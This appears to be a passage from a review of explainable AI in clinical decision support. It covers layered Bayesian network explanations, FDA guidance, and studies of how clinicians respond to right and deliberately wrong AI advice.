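| 1. Findings | The risk of a clotting disorder is 11%, a "14% increase" on the average trauma patient. Supporting: at least 500 ml of fluids before arrival, a consciousness score of 5 and blood in the chest (all three "very important"), and a high-energy injury. Not supporting: a systolic blood pressure of 168, no long bone fracture and a lactate of 0.9 |
| 2. Intermediate variables | Normal tissue perfusion (the supply of oxygen to the tissues): 95%, a 26% increase. Severe injury: 49%, a 230% increase |
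| 3. Findings for each intermediate variable | Normal perfusion: blood pressure, lactate and the absence of a fracture support it, and blood in the chest does not. Severe injury: the consciousness score, blood in the chest, the high-energy injury and the absence of a fracture all "partially support" it |

The first level uses the impact measure and threshold described earlier. Its weakest point is the "14% increase", which a hurried reader could take for 14 percentage points, although the risk has risen from just under 10% to 11%.

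The second level comes from the Markov blanket step described earlier, which leaves only perfusion and injury severity. The fluids are among the variables it drops, because the doctor already knows about them.

These two variables summarize the case. The patient is more than three times as likely as the average trauma patient to be severely injured, which raises the risk of a clotting disorder, but the tissues are very probably still getting enough oxygen, which lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the risk is close to average. A doctor could understand this at once, but the program prints the two probabilities without indicating that one variable raises the risk and the other lowers it.

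The third level grows because it repeats the analysis of supporting and conflicting findings for each intermediate variable. It has up to four headings per variable and can list every important finding again under each one. This patient's printout has eight headings, five of which contain only "NONE", and eight entries. With seven findings and five intermediate variables, a printout could have 20 headings and 35 entries. For large networks, Kyrimi and colleagues suggest adding a fourth level to cover the Markov blankets of the intermediate variables, which would multiply the text again.

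Even so, some questions have no answer at any level. The fluids top the first list, but the third level does not mention them, presumably because they bear on the clotting disorder directly, so a doctor who kept reading would not learn why they matter so much. For the invented patient with breathlessness and heart failure, the explanation would stop at the first level because no unobserved variable lies between those findings and pneumonia. The physician would have no way to find out from it why heart failure counts against pneumonia.

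### "Very important" above, "partially support" below

One clinician asked why blood in the chest was labelled "very important" at the beginning but only "partially supporting" at the third level. The two labels measure different things.

The program calls a dominant finding "very important." For this patient, that means a supporting finding without which the risk would fall below the average patient's. This condition is easy to meet here because the supporting and conflicting findings nearly cancel out. In a patient whose risk had risen to 80%, the same blood in the chest might not qualify. A conflicting finding is never called "very important," however strong it is, because the program puts all conflicting findings in one category.

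"Partially support" marks a mixed effect, which can arise only when a variable has more than two states, as perfusion and injury severity do. Invented figures show how blood in the chest could have one:

| Injury severity | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trauma patient | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| All findings except blood in the chest | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| All findings | 20% | 31% | 49% |

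The findings together make a mild injury less likely and moderate and severe injuries more likely. Blood in the chest also makes a mild injury less likely and a severe one more likely, but it makes a moderate one less likely. Because of this one difference, the program classifies it as a finding that "partially supports" severe injury, although it raises the probability of severe injury by 14 points.

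A finding could even make severe injury slightly less likely and still appear under this heading if it agreed strongly enough with the overall change for the other two states. That might be why the absence of a fracture appears there, where few doctors would expect it, but they can't check this from the heading.

The same heading can also be good news for one variable and bad news for another. Blood in the chest "supports" a clotting disorder and "does not support" normal perfusion, and both are bad for the patient. The program could avoid most of this by printing how the probability of the important state changes, such as "blood in the chest raises the probability of severe injury from 35% to 49%".

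### What 16 clinicians made of it

Kyrimi and colleagues showed ten real cases to 16 clinicians, most of them very experienced. For each case, the clinicians first gave their own impression of the risk, ranked the information by importance and said what they would do next. They then saw the network's prediction and answered again. Each clinician saw only the prediction for half the cases and the prediction with an explanation for the other half. The researchers matched the two sets of cases by complexity and the two groups of clinicians by expertise.

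| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did explanations raise trust in the prediction? | No significant difference (p = 0.82) |
| Did they raise the assessed risk in patients who had the disorder? | Yes (p = 0.048) |
| Did they lower it in patients who did not? | No significant difference (p = 0.98) |
| Did they make the prediction more useful for confirming an assessment? | No significant difference (p = 0.36) |
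| Did they make it more useful for revising one? | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
| Did clinicians change their planned actions? | No |
| Was the explanation clear? | 65% of ratings were 5 or more out of 7 |

The higher risk assessments are the only sign that the explanations improved anyone's judgement, and the evidence for them is fragile. The p-value is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it is one of eight in the paper, which reports no correction for multiple tests. For patients without the disorder, the p-value was 0.98. If the test was one-sided, as its wording suggests, this would mean that explanations tended to raise the assessed risk in these patients too, making clinicians more worried in general without helping them tell the two groups apart. One clinician commented that the weighting leaned towards a higher chance of the disorder, which fits a display that marks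 only supporting findings as "very important".

The researchers also checked whether the explanations matched clinical reasoning. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had named. But they did not penalise extra findings, so a program that listed every finding would have scored 100%.

Before the study, a group of clinicians picked only cases in which the network was right, so the results cannot show whether any of the three levels would help a clinician catch a mistake. The predictions also nearly always matched what participants expected, which Kyrimi and colleagues suggest may be why trust and actions did not change. They add that trauma teams follow standard steps when a patient arrives, whatever the predicted risk.

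The clinicians' comments are more directly relevant to layering. They liked the first level, and one called it a useful brief explanation. They found the third too wordy and complicated, and the phrase "partially support" unclear. One wanted colour coding for "the heat of battle", and Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that clinicians would prefer fewer words and perhaps some graphics. All three levels were text, so the study did not test a design in which a short list opens into a graph. In the murder survey, a table with the same three levels confused lay readers more than any other format, which is another reason to try a different format for the lower levels.

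### Opening one branch at a time

An older method keeps the lower layers short by showing detail for only one branch. Šutovský (2013) developed it in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* for public health officials who watch for disease outbreaks. The network has a small subnetwork for each person in the population, so there are too many findings to list.

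The explanation has three layers. The top layer gives the probability of an outbreak, and the middle layer shows which diseases could be causing it. The bottom layer groups people who have the same findings and shows how strongly each group counts for or against the chosen disease. In one example, an outbreak is almost certain, and botulism has a probability of 99.8%, compared with 0.1% for plague. The groups that point to botulism include 36 patients who have difficulty swallowing and 29 with slurred speech. Another group contains the 422,527 people who did not visit an emergency department.

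In the top two layers, the program keeps the most probable possibilities until they account for a chosen share of the total probability. In the bottom layer, it keeps the findings that count strongly enough for or against the disease and merges the rest into a single "neutral" entry. By default, the display follows the branch with the highest scores, but the user can click to open another. An official who suspected plague could select it and see the findings for and against it. The third level of the trauma explanation, by contrast, prints every branch at once.

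The same approach could work for a single patient. The findings that affect "severe injury" would stay hidden until the doctor opened it, and opening it would show only those findings.

Šutovský's experiment is also a better model for testing layers than the trauma evaluation, because it included some wrong advice. The 22 participants were 18 graduate students, three undergraduates and a faculty member. They assessed 16 simulated scenarios, each covering 11 days of emergency department visits. First they saw only daily counts of patients with each complaint. On the second pass, they also saw the system's probabilities, with an explanation in half of the scenarios. In two scenarios, a deliberately biased network supplied the advice. Participants estimated the probability of an outbreak, named the disease and estimated how many infected patients had arrived, so Šutovský could check their answers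 against the simulation.

The 22 participants each assessed two scenarios with wrong advice, which gives only 44 assessments, and only about half of those came with an explanation. Participants also had a table of the correct probabilities and were told to check the advice against it, but no physician has such a table on a ward. When an explanation was provided, it was already on the main screen, so the experiment compares having an explanation with not having one and does not test whether people would open it.

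### A tool for infants at risk of cerebral palsy

Developers can misjudge which explanations clinicians will want to open. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it brought an AI tool into a children's clinic. The tool uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, and they rely heavily on intuition about how the child moves.

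The developers expected the clinicians to demand an explanation of how the model worked, and had spent much effort on methods such as SHAP. The developers got no useful answers when they asked the clinicians what they needed, even with mock-ups. So they showed three clinicians only the prediction and waited to see what questions came up. The clinicians saw it for nine infants, each time after deciding on further treatment.

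The model predicted a 1% risk for the first infant. The clinicians, who had also found no cause for concern, shrugged. The model predicted 1% for the second infant too, but this time they had seen some slightly worrying signs. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip three times, pointing at the screen, until her colleagues saw what she saw. The developers copied this practice by adding a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. The third infant's overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist and decided it was probably a coincidence, since they saw no other signs.

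The eighth infant's predicted risk was 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

A plain risk graph was therefore enough to prompt the clinicians to check carefully, especially when the prediction differed from their own view. The graph worked because it led them to information they could judge for themselves. A Bayesian network for pneumonia might do the same by linking "breathlessness" to the nurse's note or "heart failure" to the echocardiogram report.

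Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians who keep finding plausible reasons for a model's predictions may come to believe that it thinks as they do, and trust it more than they should. The graph shows when the predicted risk was higher but not what raised it. Hanne found a clenched fist in that part of the video, but something else may have raised the prediction.

The study is also small, and it does not report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy, so readers cannot tell whether the second look at the eighth infant was worthwhile. Two of its authors had worked on the project and served as informants, and one of them may benefit financially from the tool. However, the main observations come from 73 hours that another researcher spent in the clinic.

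### What the US regulator asks for

American rules encourage layered explanations, though not by that name. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

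FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing, in the software or its labelling, the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how they built and tested the software, and what data they used. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values for each patient. The agency wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make more detail available as appropriate, so that users aren't overloaded. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

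A layered causal graph could supply much of this. But the guidance does not require a graph, and one of its examples is software that only shows how a patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. The recommendations are not binding, so developers can use other approaches. Software that fails a criterion can still reach the market, but as a regulated device.

Time pressure is a larger obstacle. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they must act urgently. A network that predicts a clotting disorder in the first ten minutes after a trauma patient arrives would almost certainly count as a device in the United States, however well its developers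 arranged the layers of explanation. Sepsis alarms probably would too, although the boundary is unclear. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without settling which decisions are time-critical.

The same idea may shape the rules for tools built on language models. In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in the paper FDA considers whether a user knows enough to evaluate an output independently, and asks about tools for generalists rather than specialists. A specialist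 might check a two-line summary from memory, while a generalist might need the second layer to check anything.

The fourth criterion is about what software enables clinicians to do, so a display with a complete and accurate second layer could meet it even if no clinician ever opened that layer.

### Detail that nobody opens

Reasoning shown on demand can help physicians catch errors only if they open it. In a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and a physician who opens the reasoning behind a wrong prediction notices the error half the time. If physicians open the reasoning in one case in ten, regardless of whether the prediction is right, they will open it for ten of the wrong predictions, catch five errors and miss the other 95. If they opened it every time, they would catch 50.

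Physicians would probably do better than this, because they would open the reasoning more often when a prediction surprised them, as Hanne did. But the errors they missed would be the ones that didn't surprise them. If the network and the physician are wrong in the same direction, as the survival network and the neurosurgeons were for patients who lived unexpectedly long, the physician has no reason to check the reasoning.

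The display could open the second layer automatically when findings conflict with the prediction. But if a single conflict were enough to open it, it would open for nearly every patient. If each of 12 findings independently had a 20% chance of conflicting, 93% of patients would have at least one conflict. Many trainees already find sepsis alerts disruptive, and they would soon learn to close the extra panel without reading it.

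The label "conflicting" is also a poor trigger because it depends on the direction of the overall change. In the invented network, heart failure conflicts with the slight rise from 10% to 11.7%. If patients with both diseases were breathless 78% of the time rather than 95%, the probability would be 9.8%, slightly below the prior, and heart failure would count as supporting the fall. The panel would then stay closed, even though heart failure still lowered the estimate by about 37 points.

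A better rule would show the reasoning when removing a single finding would change the decision. If the physician treats for pneumonia when its probability is above 40%, heart failure meets this test under either set of figures, because the estimate would be about 47% without it. The Leipzig display already marks such findings with a grey circle. Missing or unexpected values, which the FDA wants software to point out, would be another sensible trigger.

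The display could also open when the physician disagrees with the prediction, but this requires her own estimate for comparison. In the Norwegian clinic this took no extra work, because the clinicians had always reached their own conclusion first. On a ward, the physician would have to enter an estimate before seeing the result, which takes time and might annoy her. Automatic opening also takes away some of her control. Sporsem and colleagues cite research by Chazette and Schneider in which users wanted to decide when explanations appear, and too much information was one of the drawbacks.

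None of these triggers addresses errors that the network and the physician share and that no single finding would reverse. To catch some of them, the display could show the network's reasoning automatically in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in 20. Most would still go undetected because they would fall outside the sample.

Logs of what clinicians open would show whether such rules work. Kyrimi and colleagues used questionnaires, and Sporsem and colleagues used observation and interviews, so neither study can show how often clinicians would open a layer in routine use. A useful log would record whether the layer opened by itself or at the physician's request, how long it stayed open, her decision before and after, and whether the prediction was right. Counting clicks alone could mislead, because physicians tend to open the reasoning in difficult cases, where they make more mistakes anyway.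 The cases in the random sample would be no harder than the rest, so if physicians corrected more wrong predictions in them, the difference would be due to the opened layer.

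## Effects on clinical decisions

Logs of this kind would show whether explanations lead to better decisions, but most studies measure something easier, such as whether clinicians like an explanation. Studies in this area measure at least five outcomes, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
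| Liking | Clinicians choose or rank formats | Whether they understand the one they chose |
| Felt understanding | Clinicians rate how well they understand an explanation | Whether their rating is accurate |
| Tested understanding | Clinicians predict what the model would do with a different patient | Whether they can recognise a wrong prediction |
| Acceptance of advice | Researchers compare decisions before and after the advice | Whether the advice was right |
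| Correct decisions | Researchers compare decisions with a known answer, separately for right and wrong advice | Whether patients do better in routine care |

Many studies also collect trust ratings. These measure an attitude, so they should be grouped with ratings of liking and perceived understanding until they are compared with what clinicians do.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and could include only 82. Of the rest, 84 had no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 had participants who lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training assessing breast cancer predictions.

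According to the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, most papers on explainable AI measure understanding, trust and performance. These headings can hide the differences in the table, because "understanding" may mean a rating or a test, and good performance when the AI is right does not show how clinicians respond when it is wrong. The review also excluded studies that simulated the AI. This keeps the evidence realistic, but it probably removed some of the experiments best able to detect over-reliance, since simulation is a convenient way to plant errors, as Jacobs and colleagues did with advice on antidepressants.

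What people say about explanations and AI advice can also differ from how they act on them. In the Graphionale experiment, people were more satisfied with whichever format led them to worse decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions for treating sepsis. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who report scepticism about AI advice but still rely on it. It also cites a study in which the type of explanation affected radiologists' reliance and trust largely without their noticing.

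### When acceptance rises faster than accuracy

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clinician can fail at this by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or overriding right advice (under-reliance).

A hypothetical example shows why a study has to count both. Clinicians make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for pneumonia, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them.

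| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong advice caught, out of 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All advice accepted | 74 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |

With only two options, a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of times clinicians accepted right advice plus the number of times they rejected wrong advice, which is 64 + 10 = 74 without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them.

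A researcher who measured only acceptance would report a large success, or a small one if they measured only accuracy, but either way would miss that the clinicians now catch two errors instead of ten. The clinicians would be right 80 times if they accepted every recommendation without reading it, which is slightly better than they do now.

The gain in accuracy depends on how good the AI is. Here explanations raise acceptance of right advice from 80% to 95% and acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 90%. If p is the proportion of advice that is right, the change in the proportion of correct decisions is

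0.15p − 0.40(1 − p)

Explanations increase these clinicians' correct decisions only when the model is right more than about 73% of the time. With a model that was right 60% of the time, explanations would reduce their correct decisions from 68 to 61. A hospital could have this problem when its patients differ from those in the model's training data.

Even at 80%, the explanations might do net harm. They lead clinicians to accept 12 more pieces of correct advice and 8 more of wrong advice. Patients are worse off if following wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as ignoring correct advice.

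A study that includes only correct advice cannot detect any of this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such an experiment and acknowledges the limitation.

### A ranked chart with a written interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, measures how much clinicians accepted an AI's advice. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each written case, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the formats.

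They measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the AI advises four. The weight is 0 if she stays at two, 0.5 if she changes to three, and 1 if she changes to four.

| Average | Result only | With SHAP chart | With SHAP chart and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
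| Weight of advice | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |
| Trust score | About 26 | About 29 | About 31 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | About 19 | About 27 | About 32 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Senior staff changed most, with their average weight of advice rising from 0.34 when they saw only the result to 0.73 with the interpretation. Among clinicians in surgical departments, trust and usability ratings rose significantly, but the increase in weight of advice, from 0.48 to 0.58, was not significant. Across all participants, however, trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance.

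These measures cannot detect over-reliance. A surgeon who abandons a correct order for wrong advice scores 1, the same as a surgeon who corrects a mistake. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to include wrong advice and report the responses to it separately. The higher acceptance could therefore be a benefit, a danger or both. The written interpretation also always came with the chart, so the results do not show how well it would work alone.

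### Clinicians shown a biased model

An older randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), directly tested the effect of wrong advice on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

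Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
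|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible but not established. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still did clearly worse than with no AI, so the study does not suggest that heatmaps can make a biased model safe.

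According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this information, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that bone density indicates age and conclude that the prediction was based on age.

### Radiologists and GPT-4's mistakes

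Newer trials have tested the effects of wrong advice from language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, gives the full results of the radiology trial described earlier, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

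| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Radiologists agreed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians evaluate advice critically, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

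Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis may have arisen because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That analysis left out cases in which the formats could have made the most difference.

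Radiologists agreed with many of GPT-4's wrong answers when it presented them as lists. Brevity does not explain this, because the lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step texts (209 words against 189). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set and discourage readers from considering a sixth. However, the comparison is limited because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and only four to seven per format. The study also did not record what radiologists would have diagnosed before seeing GPT-4's answer, so some may have made the same mistakes without it. Radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so a survey of helpfulness would not have revealed these differences.

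### Citations that support the wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 16 written questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first recorded their own answers, then saw a language model's answer, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

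The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the model right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the model wrong.

The second figure combines two sets of cases with very different results. Physicians who thought none of the passages supported the model's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

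This does not prove that the citations misled them, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think a passage supported it. Even so, the finding is a warning for any explanation that displays evidence, because a physician can check a source, correctly find it relevant and still make the wrong diagnosis.

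### Family doctors and skin conditions

Primary care physicians seemed much more resistant to wrong advice in an experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The 153 physicians each diagnosed 12 skin images, and the AI was wrong about two or three of them on average. The physicians saw the AI's prediction alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or text from a language model. Wrong predictions had little effect on their accuracy in any format.

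But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice therefore mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The same resistance would be more impressive in a task that physicians usually get right.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with the prediction and text, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives no good evidence that adding text helped or harmed them.

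Physicians may also defer more when they see the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw text from the language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. The deferential label is crude for such a hard task. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every case where the AI was wrong, and would then be counted as deferential. The comparison is still useful because the task was equally hard in both orders.

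### More than two choices

Rejecting wrong advice is enough in a yes-or-no decision, but a physician treating sepsis must still choose among many combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment in advance. The researchers chose types of cases that their AI handled poorly.

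| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the types of advice significantly improved decisions compared with no advice, though physicians made significantly better decisions with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the AI's errors.

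Physicians partly over-relied on the single recommendation. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, and these choices were far more often optimal than treatments further away. Measuring only acceptance would have counted them as rejections. Some physicians also wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient, and one said it felt "like someone else was watching over me".

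### Clinicians' concerns and measured benefit

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that used interviews or focus groups. Clinicians generally considered the decision support systems useful but worried about over-reliance and a loss of professional autonomy. They found SHAP plots hard to interpret and wanted short, high-level information with simple graphics. One clinician was concerned about the "mental gymnastics" of reading an explanation at three in the morning.

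Clinicians used explanations mainly to validate the system's output. In one of the studies, they distrusted a result less when it agreed with their own view. That is reasonable unless the clinician and the model make the same error, as the neurosurgeons and the survival network did.

In medical imaging, too, the benefit clinicians perceive can differ from the benefit measured. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations that highlight influential parts of an image often improved clinicians' perceptions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or recognisable medical concepts were associated with improvements in both perceptions and decisions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*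 (2026) concludes more broadly that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that standard, several studies of graphs, rules and written arguments would be high-risk, including one with six paediatricians and another with eight epilepsy physicians.

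### How far the results apply to graphs and rules

None of the trials in this section that gave clinicians wrong advice tested a causal graph or an if-then rule. The clinicians saw heatmaps, similar images, written reasoning, citations or plain recommendations. The npj Digital Medicine study tested a ranked chart but measured only acceptance and attitudes. The review by Van Dort and colleagues focuses on methods for explaining opaque models and leaves out models that people can read directly, such as decision trees.

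The evidence on graphs and rules themselves mostly concerns the first two outcomes. For example, in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual. One liked being able to use the tree to reach their own decision, but the comparison did not measure whether such decisions were better. The few results on decisions include the 86% agreement that Bergomi and colleagues could not trace to any one explanation, and the unchanged plans in the trauma study by Kyrimi and colleagues.

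Effect sizes from other formats should not be expected to carry over to graphs, because a heatmap marks a place on an image and leaves the clinician to work out what it means, while a graph names its variables. If the biased pneumonia model had come with a graph or a ranked chart, the display could have named "aged 80 or over" as the main influence, which would be much easier to notice than highlighted bones. But older people do get pneumonia more often, so a physician might find that influence reasonable.

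The problem with citations probably carries over to causal graphs, because a true arrow can still support a wrong diagnosis. Pneumonia causes breathlessness in general, so the graph contains that arrow whether or not pneumonia explains this patient's breathlessness. If nobody has examined the heart, the invented network gives a 47.5% probability of pneumonia, and a physician who checks the arrow will find nothing wrong with it. A graph that also shows heart failure as an unexamined cause gives her a reason to order the echocardiogram, which a supporting citation may not.

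Whether a physician would act on a causal graph probably depends on how much effort it takes to check. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly. A small graph with one unexamined cause might meet that condition for a physician who already knows how to read it, but a graph of 37 nodes almost certainly would not.
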